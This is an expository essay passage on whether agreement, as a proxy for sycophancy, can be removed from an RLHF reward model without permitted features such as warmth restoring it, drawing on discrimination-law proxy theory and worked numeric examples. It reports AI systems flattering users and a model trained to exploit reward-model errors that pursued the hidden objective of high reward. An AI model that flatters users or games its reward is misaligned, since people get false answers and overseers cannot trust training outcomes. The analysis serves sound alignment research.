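# Can a forbidden objective be removed from a learned reward without proxies bringing it back?

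## Learned rewards and what it means to remove a goal from one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model when nobody can write a formula for good behaviour. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores any response. The first model, called the policy, then learns to produce responses that score well. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it beside supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. Learned rewards are used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and tact.

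The scores reflect the raters' habits as well as their judgment. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a small language model on a reward learned from human ratings of long answers. Its average answer grew from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230, and when the team compared answers of similar length, only about 2% of the gain in reward remained. Reward models have improved since then, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) still reports problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy) in five high-quality ones, despite earlier attempts to fix them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it validated users' doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down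 clicks as one likely cause.

Developers usually try to remove a forbidden goal from a learned reward by deleting or penalising the feature linked to it, erasing that feature from the model's internals, or filtering the training examples. Whether this also removes the goal depends on how the reward turns into behaviour.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard recipe for a reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ is then

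P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

The predicted choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 0, either response is equally likely to win. The higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the comparisons fix scores only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

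A reward model is a language model with a new last layer. It processes the prompt and the response, and at the final token it has a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that represents the text. The new layer is linear. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to give the score. No part of the model is labeled "agreement" or "length". If the score depends on agreement, that is because something in the hidden state varies with agreement and the last layer gives it weight.

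### From a score to a policy

Training the policy on the raw score alone would push it towards whatever strange text happens to score highest. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The policy π maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses lies from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution:

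π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one response scores one point higher than another, its relative odds are multiplied by 2.7 at β = 1, by 7.4 at β = 0.5, and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it pushes towards it. A response that the reference policy never gives stays at probability zero, however well it would score.

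Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive from it an identity for any behaviour one cares to measure. Call the behaviour g. Going from the reference policy to the optimum changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the reference policy's responses to the prompt. When the penalty is strong, this is close to Cov(g, r)/β. So a behaviour grows if it tends to occur in high-scoring responses. Whether the reward was designed to respond to g, or contains any term for g at all, makes no difference.

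The researchers tested the idea on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model produce several candidates and kept the highest-scoring one, a substitute for full training that takes less compute. Increasing the number of candidates made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and less common on the rest.

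### A support assistant

An invented example will make the later arguments easier to check. A company trains an assistant to answer customers, some of whom are mistaken. For example, one customer writes that the warranty lasts three years when it lasts two. Each response has three measurable properties: correctness (C), or how accurate it is; agreement (A), or how far it endorses what the customer said; and warmth (W), or how friendly it sounds. Across the reference policy's responses, each property has mean 0 and variance 1. A and W have a correlation of 0.6, so responses one standard deviation above the mean in warmth average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in agreement. C is uncorrelated with both.

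Raters score each response by

C + 0.5A + 0.2W.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these weights mean that a response one standard deviation more correct than its rival, and otherwise equal, wins 73% of comparisons. The same advantage in agreement wins 62%, and in warmth 55%. The designers are willing to reward correctness and warmth, but they forbid rewarding agreement (A).

The figure of 0.6 is made up, but a positive link between warmth and agreement is realistic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five language models to sound warmer, and the warm versions were about 40% more likely to affirm users' wrong beliefs. When three of the models were fine-tuned in the same way to sound cold, most of the damage did not appear. Even when the user had expressed no belief, the warm models' factual error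 rate rose by about 7 percentage points. Treating C as uncorrelated with warmth is therefore a simplification that removes a conflict real designers face.

### A feature is not an objective

The designers' rule forbids A, a measurable property of a response, but they are worried about an assistant that tells customers what they want to hear, whether or not it is true. A is a forbidden feature, and telling people what they want to hear is a forbidden objective. Shapira and colleagues make the same distinction in their definitions. Their measure of agreement does not depend on the facts, but they count agreement as sycophancy only when the user's stance is false, so agreeing with a customer who has read the warranty correctly is not sycophancy.

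*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for whether an agent is pursuing an outcome, and the test can work from behaviour alone. In its simplest form, an agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were guaranteed to be wrecked anyway, he would still want the fire, so wrecking the car was a side effect.

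Suppose an assistant tells the mistaken customer he is right about the warranty when it could have corrected him politely. If the correction would have been an equally good choice for the policy had it left him feeling just as endorsed, the policy was pursuing agreement. If the correction would have been as good only had it been equally warm, the policy was pursuing warmth, and the agreement was a side effect. The customer gets the wrong date either way, but the difference matters for a repair. Agreement that only accompanies warmth should fade once the policy has another way to be warm, while agreement that the policy pursues should persist.

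A rule against using the feature limits what the reward may respond to, but it doesn't limit which outcomes the policy produces, and most outcomes can be reached in more than one way. For example, an assistant can endorse a mistake without using any phrase that an agreement detector would catch, by answering the question as though its premise were true or by leaving out the one fact that contradicts it. Shapira and colleagues concede that any practical detector will have trouble telling neutrality from soft endorsement.

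The clearest demonstration is an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them. The model also exploited the other 5, as well as new errors that it learned about only from a prompt. Marks and colleagues concluded that it had acquired the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, by which they mean that it behaved consistently with that goal even in settings absent from training. If a developer had then banned all 47 features, the ban would have covered every behaviour that training had reinforced, but the objective would have survived.

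Marks and colleagues deliberately built this model using documents that nearly stated the objective, so the result shows that a list of features and an objective can differ, but gives little evidence of how often they do in ordinary training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a version of the model for others to study. A more basic problem in ordinary training is that nobody has the full list of features. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) used an automated search to find that a leading open reward model often favours hallucinated content and redundant spacing, which few designers would have thought to forbid.

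### Four senses of "removed"

When a developer reports having removed agreement from a reward, the claim can mean any of four things.

1. Inputs: the reward no longer takes the feature as an input. In the support example, the formula contains C and W and no A.
2. Representation: nobody can read the concept from the reward model's hidden state. The usual standard is linear guardedness, under which no linear predictor recovers the concept better than a constant guess.
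3. Audit: the reward does not rise with the feature on the audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses on which developers check the reward model.
4. Policy: the trained policy no longer pursues the objective.

Customers only ever meet the policy, and success in any of the other senses can leave it as sycophantic as before.

Removing agreement from a reward's inputs may not stop the reward from favoring it. The covariance identity depends only on whether agreeable responses tend to score well, not on which inputs the reward uses, and they can score well because of permitted features that usually accompany agreement. A permitted feature that carries the influence of a forbidden one is called a proxy. The input sense of removal is hard even to apply to a neural reward model, since the model processes the whole text, including the agreement.

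Cleaning the representation is a deeper intervention, but it changes only the reward model. The policy has its own weights and can still detect what a customer believes. The guarantee also covers only the responses on which the developers fitted the erasure. Training moves the policy towards other responses (the policy-induced distribution), where the same hidden state may again vary with agreement.

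The audit sense of removal sounds closest to what the designers want, but it is hard to achieve. Singhal and colleagues balanced their comparison data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On one dataset, the correlation between score and length barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. On the other two, it roughly vanished, but the reward models became much worse at predicting raters' choices. In one case, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, not far above guessing.

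Even if an audit of average scores finds no preference for agreement, the trained policy can still favor it. The optimum depends on exp(r/β), which weights the highest scores heavily, and an average can hide those scores. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses agree with the customer and half correct him. Every correction scores 0. One in ten of the agreeing responses scores 3 and the rest score −1/3, so they also average 0 and the audit finds no preference. The trained policy nevertheless agrees 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.5. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of the same kind.

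A more thorough audit would catch that case by looking at the top scores. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that no audit score can certify the policy by itself. The paper constructs four situations that differ only in the reference policy. On the audit data, the original reward, the repaired reward, the true quality of the responses and all their measured features have the same joint distribution in all four situations, so any score computed from that data is also the same. But the outcomes after training differ. The repair may succeed cleanly, succeed while the policy drifts onto a second bias, lower quality, or end in bias substitution, where the policy moves onto another bias with no gain in true quality. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur.

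The GPT-4o episode is a weak instance. OpenAI reported that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" before release, but it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so the update never passed an audit on agreement.

Removal in the earlier senses is not necessary for removal in the last sense either. If the reference policy gives the correct warranty period such high probability that it almost never endorses the customer's mistake, a reward that favours agreement has almost nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues also derive a fix that keeps sycophancy at its reference level by subtracting a penalty proportional to A whenever the user's stance is false. To compute that penalty, the reward has to take agreement as an input, which removal in the input sense forbids.

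## When one feature stands in for another

The theory of proxies comes from discrimination law. In the middle of the twentieth century, US laws barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, and many firms responded with redlining, refusing to serve areas where most residents were Black. The firms no longer used race in their decisions, but using addresses had the same effect. A reward model with no input for agreement can go wrong in the same way if it scores warm replies highly because they tend to agree with the user.

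Nearly all researchers condemn proxy discrimination, but they disagree about what it is. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) breaks the competing definitions into a few relations between the suspected proxy, the forbidden trait and the model's output. The weakest relation is capacity, which is how accurately the proxy predicts the trait. Stricter definitions also require that the model uses the proxy, or that it does so because the proxy predicts the trait.

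### Predicting the trait and influencing the output

Capacity alone is a poor definition of a proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia using a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. The test result correlates with race, so it has capacity, but it bears directly on the disease, and it seems odd to call it a proxy for race. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that many sets of features also have the capacity to stand in for a protected trait in models that do not use them that way.

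*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use by two conditions. The result of some intermediate step in the model's calculation must be associated with the protected trait, and changing that result while holding the other inputs fixed must be able to change the output. In the paper's example, a bank decides on home loans. If the bank uses zip codes to sort applicants by race, that is proxy use. If it favours a set of zip codes unrelated to race, that is not proxy use, even though an applicant's full zip code would still reveal race. A bank that sorts by race could hide it by also offering loans to people with little interest in borrowing, who would probably decline. Approvals would no longer vary with race, but this would still be proxy use because the model would still contain the sorting step.

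A step counts as a proxy only if the step and the trait predict each other. Datta and colleagues require both directions because, with enough inputs, some combination will predict almost any trait, so a one-way rule would ban most machine-learned models. The two-way rule sometimes gives odd results. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a person's locker number reveals their sex, but their sex does not reveal the number. The locker number is therefore not a proxy, although the locker room it identifies is.

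Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, give a version for linear models, which suits reward models better because their last layer is linear. Any portion of the weighted sum can be a proxy. Its association is its squared correlation with the forbidden trait, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the whole score. A model has proxy use if some portion's association and influence both pass set thresholds. Suppose the support company leaves agreement out and fits the reward to the same ratings, so that the weight on warmth rises from 0.2 to about 0.5. In the resulting reward, C + 0.5W, the warmth term has an association of 0.36 with agreement and an influence of 0.2. If the designers had instead set the weight to 0.2 by hand, the association would still be 0.36, but the influence would be about 0.04. Whether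 either reward has proxy use depends on the chosen thresholds.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For them a proxy is something that the protected trait affects, directly or through other variables, and that the analyst chooses to label as a proxy. A model with output R is free of proxy discrimination if forcing the proxy P to one value or another makes no difference to the distribution of R:

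P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to merely looking at cases where the proxy happens to equal p.

The analyst can also label a variable as resolving, meaning that the trait may acceptably affect the output through it. Admissions at Berkeley are the standard example. Women were admitted at a lower rate than men overall because they applied to more competitive departments, but at a slightly higher rate after adjustment for department. Anyone who accepts department choice as resolving will see no discrimination in the overall gap. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that it is generally impossible to tell from data alone whether a model depends on the trait only through resolving variables, because different causal graphs can produce identical data.

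The result of the test depends on these labels. If the support company labels warmth as a proxy for agreement, any reward for warmth fails the test, including the 0.2 that raters gave to warmth for its own sake. Tschantz also doubts that a proxy must be an effect of the trait. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs could hire people who are willing to gather shopping carts. This substitution works even though neither trait causes the other, because good health leads to both lower healthcare costs and willingness to gather carts.

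### Why a feature has its weight

None of these tests shows why the model relies on the feature, which is central to the definition in Prince and Schwarcz's *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because of that harm. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model controlled for genetic risk, but would predict them as well as before if it controlled for race. The insurer is using a proxy for genetic information and probably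 not one for race, although Black applicants may bear more of the cost.

This reasoning leads to the omitted-variable test, which compares the suspected feature's weight in a model fitted without the forbidden trait to its weight in a model fitted with it. In the support example, warmth has a weight of about 0.5 when the model leaves out agreement and 0.2 when it includes agreement. So about 0.3 of the 0.5, or 60%, comes from warmth standing in for agreement. The hand-set weight of 0.2 includes none of this, though warmth has the same association with agreement.

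*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes a version of this test for auditing insurers. The auditor regresses the insurer's prices on a suspected feature and other rating factors, with and without the protected trait, and flags the feature if its weight changes by more than 10% and the change is statistically significant. Anyone adapting this to a reward model would need to run it on the raters' judgments instead of the reward's scores. If the reward is C + 0.5W, regressing its scores on correctness (C) and warmth (W) gives warmth a weight of 0.5 whether or not the auditor includes agreement, because agreement isn't in the formula. An audit of the scores would therefore pass the reward even if most of the weight on warmth came from warmth standing in for agreement.

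The test also fails when two features predict the outcome equally well. In Tschantz's example, ridge regression, a common method that penalises large weights, gives each feature a weight of 0.5 when both are present and a weight of 1 when the other is absent. Each then looks like a proxy for the other, and only knowledge of the subject can show which one is.

A model can learn to use this kind of proxy without anyone intending it. Training adjusts the model to reduce its prediction errors, so a feature that reduces them gains weight regardless of why it helps. Prince and Schwarcz call proxying "virtually inevitable" when the forbidden trait is directly predictive, meaning that no permitted data captures its predictive power more directly. In that case, removing the obvious proxies only shifts the weight to less obvious ones.

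The problem should be milder when the forbidden trait only stands in for something measurable. Suppose an employer needs tall workers but has no data on height and is forbidden to consider sex. A model might use Netflix viewing habits, because they predict sex and sex predicts height. If the employer adds height to the data, the viewing habits are no longer useful for predicting it.

### Two hard cases from reward modelling

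If a customer correctly says that the warranty lasts two years, any correct reply agrees with him. Suppose that 90% of customers are right, that every reply either endorses or rejects the customer's claim, and that half of the replies are correct both when the customer is right and when he is wrong. Correctness and agreement then have a correlation of 0.8. Does a reward for correctness use a proxy for agreement?

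By the measures of Yeom and colleagues, correctness is a proxy for agreement, with an association of 0.64 and, if the reward depends only on correctness, an influence of 1. If only half of the customers were right, the association would fall to zero, although the reward would be the same. Datta and colleagues add a separate human judgment about whether a given proxy use is acceptable, and a sensible judge would accept this one. A causal graph could include an arrow from agreement to correctness, since agreeing with this customer makes the reply correct. The reward would then pass if the designers labeled correctness as a resolving variable and fail if they labeled it as a proxy.

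The omitted-variable test gives the answer the designers want without any such exemption. If raters value correctness for itself, adding agreement to the regression does not change the weight on correctness, and the agreement is as incidental as race in the Facebook example. But the test works only if some customers in the data are mistaken. If every customer is right, an answer is correct exactly when it agrees with the customer, and the ratings contain no information about which of the two the raters liked.

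Length is a harder case. Suppose the designers forbid rewarding it. Raters prefer a reply that lists the documents a customer needs for a warranty claim to one that tells him to contact support, and the preferred reply is also longer. On the association-and-influence account, detail is a proxy for length as long as the two occur together. Once a policy learns to pad its replies, the association weakens and the same reward might pass. On the causal account, detail is not a proxy, because adding detail makes a reply longer and not the other way round. Length can still influence the score directly, and the designers can check this by adding uninformative filler and seeing whether the score rises.

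The omitted-variable test adds length to the regression. The part of detail's weight that disappears came from raters' preference for length, and the rest belongs to detail. The height example suggests that length may instead be the stand-in, with raters liking long replies mainly because they contain more detail. Banning length without measuring detail would then move the weight to other features that go with detail, such as headings and bullet points. Singhal and colleagues found that balancing the data for length could make a reward model much worse at predicting raters' choices. This is consistent with length standing in for detail, but also with raters simply liking long answers.

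For someone repairing a reward, the borrowed weight seems the most useful quantity, because the designers never intended it. On this view, a permitted feature is a proxy to the extent that its weight comes from predicting the forbidden feature.

### Whether everything is a proxy

Almost any property of a reply, perhaps even its punctuation, will correlate somewhat with agreement. If every correlated feature counts as a proxy, banning proxies would leave almost nothing for a reward to use. Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse a great many features, and that research trying to eliminate proxy discrimination as such will have to adopt an artificially narrow definition or disallow almost all classification. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) similarly argues that a flat legal prohibition on proxies makes little sense in most cases, with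 a limited exception for perfect or near-perfect substitutes.

The objection succeeds against capacity but is much weaker against borrowed weight. Correctness correlates strongly with agreement when most customers are right, but it can still have no borrowed weight. Punctuation may have a little, which a threshold can deal with.

Choosing a threshold still takes judgment, and Huang and Hooker say that their 10% is a researcher's choice. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, shows that a fixed threshold can also treat groups unequally. If an auditor calls a feature a proxy when some value of it makes a person 95% likely to belong to a group, that value has to be 19 times as common among members as among others when the group is half of the population, but about 614 times as common when the group is 3%. By the same arithmetic, if only 3% of an assistant's replies endorse a mistake,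 a fixed cutoff of 95% would fail to flag almost every feature correlated with endorsement. Sharma recommends fixing the ratio and letting the cutoff vary, and suggests calibrating the ratio against features that people already accept, such as credit scores, which lenders may use even though they differ between demographic groups.

Sharma also objects to the US Federal Reserve's definition, which is close to the borrowed-weight one, because it makes whether a feature counts as a proxy depend on what the model is predicting. This is a drawback for a lender that wants one list of suspect variables for all its models. But it seems right for a reward model, because the designers want to know whether warmth got its weight from agreement in these particular ratings.

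Weak proxies are still a problem for the repair because they can combine into a stronger one. Yeom and colleagues give an example in which neither of two features passes both thresholds, but all of one plus 70% of the other does. A designer who checks features one at a time would miss this combination.

### Three targets

Discrimination theory separates three things that a designer might try to achieve:

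- No direct use: the reward does not take the forbidden feature as an input.
- No proxy use: no permitted feature has weight borrowed from the forbidden one.
- No association: the score does not vary with the forbidden feature at all.

Leaving the feature out only prevents its direct use. In *What is fair?*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) reject this as a solution for insurance pricing because a model can still infer protected attributes from the other data.

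Meeting the no-association target doesn't guarantee meeting the other two. The bank that hid its sorting by race has no association but relies heavily on proxies. The reverse can also happen. If most customers are right, a reward for correctness is strongly associated with agreement but may not use a proxy at all. Huang and Hooker found a similar gap in quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. After controls for risk and location, all 34 charged $34 to $158 a year more in zip codes where most residents belonged to minorities, and so failed a test of association that allows for legitimate risk factors. Only 16 exceeded the threshold for proxy discrimination. The standard formula had flagged none, because it treats the two regressions as independent when both use the same prices.

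The targets can also conflict. The reward C + 0.5W has a covariance of 0.3 with agreement. Subtracting 0.3A brings the covariance to zero, but the reward then takes agreement as an input. Kilbertus and colleagues find the same difficulty in causal graphs. A model without access to the protected trait cannot in general cancel the trait's unwanted influence without also losing the influence that the analyst accepts.

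Eliminating any association between reward and agreement is the wrong goal for sycophancy. A good reward should rise with agreement when the customer is right, because every correct reply then agrees with him, and fall with agreement when he is wrong. A reward with no relation to agreement in either case could not favour true replies over false ones. The designers need a reward that does not use proxies for agreement, and they need the policy trained on it not to use them either.

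### The argument that removal fails

The case against subtractive fixes has four premises:

1. The forbidden objective helps predict the ratings.
2. Permitted features predict the forbidden one.
3. The learner uses whatever predicts.
4. Optimisation pushes those features far enough to bring the objective back.

If all four hold, a reward with no term for agreement will still produce an assistant that tells customers what they want to hear. The first three are essentially what Prince and Schwarcz argue about insurers and employers. The fourth has no close parallel in their argument. An insurer's model scores applicants who already exist, whereas a policy writes the replies that the reward scores, and training moves it towards replies that score well.

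For the premise about ratings to hold, the forbidden objective must do more than correlate with the ratings. It must predict them in a way that the permitted features do not capture in their own right. If it has no link to the outcome, proxy discrimination cannot happen, as Prince and Schwarcz say, though unequal results still can. If raters like agreement only because it usually comes with courtesy, a good measure of courtesy should make agreement redundant, just as height made sex redundant. The premise probably holds for some prompts and not for others. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested preferred agreeing replies on a minority of prompts, which is indirect evidence about the ratings used to train them.

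The easiest premise to grant is that permitted features predict the forbidden one. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving a proxy out is enough when it affects none of the remaining features. Agreeing with someone doesn't meet that condition, because it changes the wording of much of a reply. A neural reward model also processes the whole text, so its input always contains the evidence of agreement.

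A learner cannot always use all the predictive information in its inputs, because some models cannot combine the inputs in the way required. Tschantz describes a forbidden trait that equals the product of two permitted numbers. A linear model, which can only add up weighted inputs, would struggle to reconstruct the trait, while a model that can multiply could do so exactly. But a more powerful model does not always rely more on a given proxy. If the data also include a noisy copy of the product, the linear model may rely on the copy, while the more powerful model can do without it. The limits of linear models give a reward model little protection, because only its last layer is linear.

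The premise about optimisation is the most doubtful. A strong penalty for drifting from the reference policy can keep the policy from moving far enough to matter. The correlation of 0.6 between warmth and agreement describes the reference policy's replies, and it may also change during training. The policy might learn to give warm replies that don't endorse anything, or agreeing with a mistaken customer might turn out to be the easiest way to sound warm to him.

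It also matters how well the permitted features together predict agreement. If warmth is the only proxy, agreement comes back only as a side effect. But if the reward draws on dozens of permitted features that together predict agreement almost perfectly, the policy could hardly raise them all without agreeing, and the reward would in effect be a reward for agreement.

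## Leaving the forbidden feature out of the reward

The simplest subtractive fix is to fit the reward without the forbidden feature. The support company measures correctness, warmth and agreement in each reply, deletes the agreement column, and fits a reward to the raters' scores using the other two. Omitted-variable bias, a standard result in statistics, gives the amount of agreement that comes back.

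### Where the deleted weight goes

The raters' scores are C + 0.5A + 0.2W. Split agreement into the part that warmth predicts and a remainder, V, that is uncorrelated with both warmth and correctness:

A = 0.6W + V.

Substituting this into the raters' formula gives

C + 0.5(0.6W + V) + 0.2W = C + 0.5W + 0.5V.

A reward without access to agreement has no way to use V, so the best fit is C + 0.5W. Warmth keeps the 0.2 that raters gave it and gains 0.3 from agreement. In general, if the forbidden feature has weight a and a permitted feature has weight b, leaving out the forbidden feature changes b to

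b + a × d,

where d is the permitted feature's weight in a regression that predicts the forbidden feature from all the permitted ones. The term a × d is the borrowed weight.

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) applies this formula to the algorithms that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. In its invented example, half of 100 defendants are Black, and 80% of the Black defendants have a criminal record, compared to 30% of the white ones. When the regression includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted probability of missing court, and being Black adds 33.0. Without race, a record adds 70.7 points, and the extra 16.6 come from the record standing in for race. The formula is arithmetic and holds whether or not the weights describe causes, so the support company can work out how the weight will shift to other features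 without knowing why its raters like agreement.

Fitting the reward model to comparisons instead of scores shrinks all its weights by about 5% in this example, if the features are normally distributed, because V still affects which reply the raters pick but the model can only treat that effect as noise. The weight on warmth relative to correctness still rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

### How much agreement comes back

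The raters' scores have a covariance of 0.62 with agreement. Of this, 0.5 comes directly from agreement's own weight and 0.12 comes through warmth (0.2 × 0.6). Leaving agreement out of the reward lowers the covariance to 0.30. That total includes the same 0.12, plus 0.18 from the extra weight warmth takes on (0.3 × 0.6), which restores 36% of the original direct effect.

The same 36% is the share of the variance in agreement that warmth predicts (0.6²), and this is true in general. Leaving A out of the fit replaces it with Â, the best linear prediction of A from the permitted features. The covariance between Â and A equals the variance of Â, so when A has variance 1,

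returning direct effect = a × Cov(Â, A) = a × Var(Â) = a × R²,

where R² is the share of A's variance that the permitted features predict together. The court example fits the formula. A criminal record predicts about a quarter of the variance in race there. The average predicted risk of Black defendants exceeds that of white defendants by 60 points when the model uses race, 35 when it leaves race out, and 27 when it is race-neutral. So about 8 of the 33 points return, which is also about a quarter.

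The formula shows why many weak proxies can be worse than one strong one. Suppose each permitted feature has a correlation of only 0.3 with agreement, and the features are related to each other only through agreement. One feature then predicts 9% of the variance in agreement, ten predict 50%, and a hundred predict 91%. Banning ten of the hundred would lower the figure only to 90%.

A neural reward model processes the whole reply, so R² is close to 1 and leaving out a separate agreement score removes almost nothing.

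The effect on the policy also depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. If the three properties are normally distributed across the reference policy's replies, the covariance identity for trained policies implies that optimal training raises average agreement by the reward's covariance with agreement divided by β. At β = 1, the raters' own formula would raise agreement by 0.62 standard deviations, and the reward without agreement would raise it by 0.30. At β = 0.5, the reward without agreement would raise it by 0.60, so halving the penalty would undo nearly all the benefit of leaving agreement out.

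### Deleting the feature after the fit

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) propose removing the forbidden feature's influence after fitting the model instead of before. The analyst fits the model with the feature included, so that the other features don't act as proxies for it. When scoring, the analyst gives everyone the same value of the forbidden feature, usually the average. Yang and Dobbie recommend the method for courts.

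In the support example, the fit recovers C + 0.5A + 0.2W. The company then holds A constant, which amounts to deleting the same column as before, but after the fit. The constant term adds the same amount to every reply's score, and only differences between scores matter, so the reward is in effect C + 0.2W. Its covariance with agreement is 0.12.

In models where features interact, the forbidden feature's effect is not a separate term that the analyst can hold constant. Insurance researchers use a more general version. Let μ(x, a) be the predicted rating of a reply with permitted features x and agreement a. As Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, show, a model that leaves the forbidden feature out implicitly computes

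the average of μ(x, a) over P(a | x).

It guesses how agreeable the reply is from its other features and scores it accordingly. The corrected formula in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) is

the average of μ(x, a) over P*(a),

where P* is a distribution that does not depend on x. The most natural choice is the overall distribution of a. Every reply then gets the same mix of agreement values, and the warm ones get no extra credit for probably being agreeable.

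The remaining covariance of 0.12 comes from the weight raters gave to warmth for its own sake. Bringing it to zero requires a penalty on agreement itself, as in C + 0.2W − 0.12A. The company could also drop both warmth and agreement. The table compares these options. The error is the average squared difference between the reward and the raters' scores, and the last column uses the three targets from discrimination theory.

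| Repair | Reward | Covariance with A | Error | Targets met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C + 0.5A + 0.2W | 0.62 | 0 | No proxy use |
| Leave A out of the fit | C + 0.5W | 0.30 | 0.16 | No direct use |
| Delete A after the fit | C + 0.2W | 0.12 | 0.25 | No direct use, no proxy use |
| Also penalise A | C + 0.2W − 0.12A | 0 | 0.38 | No proxy use, no association |
| Drop both A and W | C | 0 | 0.41 | All three |

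Dropping both features meets every target, but only because correctness is uncorrelated with agreement in this example. If most customers are right, correctness is also correlated with agreement, and the company would have to drop it too. Yang and Dobbie found this problem in New York court data, where all eleven inputs they tested were correlated with race. Pope and Sydnor present their method as more accurate than banning the contentious variables, and it is more accurate in the table, with an error of 0.25 compared with 0.41.

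For sycophancy, deleting agreement after fitting the reward seems the best of these options. Penalizing all agreement would also penalize agreeing with customers who are right, and penalizing only agreement with mistaken customers requires knowing who is mistaken.

### The forbidden feature has to be measured

Leaving a feature out requires no data on it, but deleting it after the fit or penalising it does. This is awkward in law, where the usual response to a forbidden trait is not to collect it. The remedies Prince and Schwarcz list include requiring firms to collect data on protected traits and requiring models that isolate the predictive power of the other variables. Yang and Dobbie found that all eight criminal justice algorithms they reviewed exclude race. They knew of no court using either of the corrections they propose, and they attribute this to the legal prohibition on using protected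 traits. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) looks for ways to correct prices when privacy rules or noise limit what an insurer knows about the trait.

An AI developer faces no such prohibition on measuring agreement, but the measurement will contain errors. Suppose the developer's agreement detector has a correlation of 0.9 with true agreement, and its errors are unrelated to warmth. Fitting with the detector's readings gives warmth a weight of 0.28 instead of 0.2, so about a quarter of the borrowed weight remains. If the correlation is 0.7, about 60% remains. A detector that partly mistakes warmth for agreement removes too much, including some of the weight that raters gave to warmth for its own sake.

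The correction is harder to apply to a neural reward model. If the model receives both the detector's reading and the full text, it can get the same information about agreement from either, and the ratings do not determine which it should use. Training may split the weight between the two, as in Tschantz's ridge regression example. If the developers then held the detector's reading constant, the weight on the text would remain.

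More varied data would help with the simple version of the problem. If the comparisons include many warm corrections and curt endorsements, warmth no longer predicts agreement, and even a fit that leaves out agreement gives warmth a weight of 0.2. The developers would still need to measure agreement to know whether the data had this balance. The covariance would also remain 0.12 on the reference policy's own replies, where warmth and agreement still go together.

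### When leaving it out is enough

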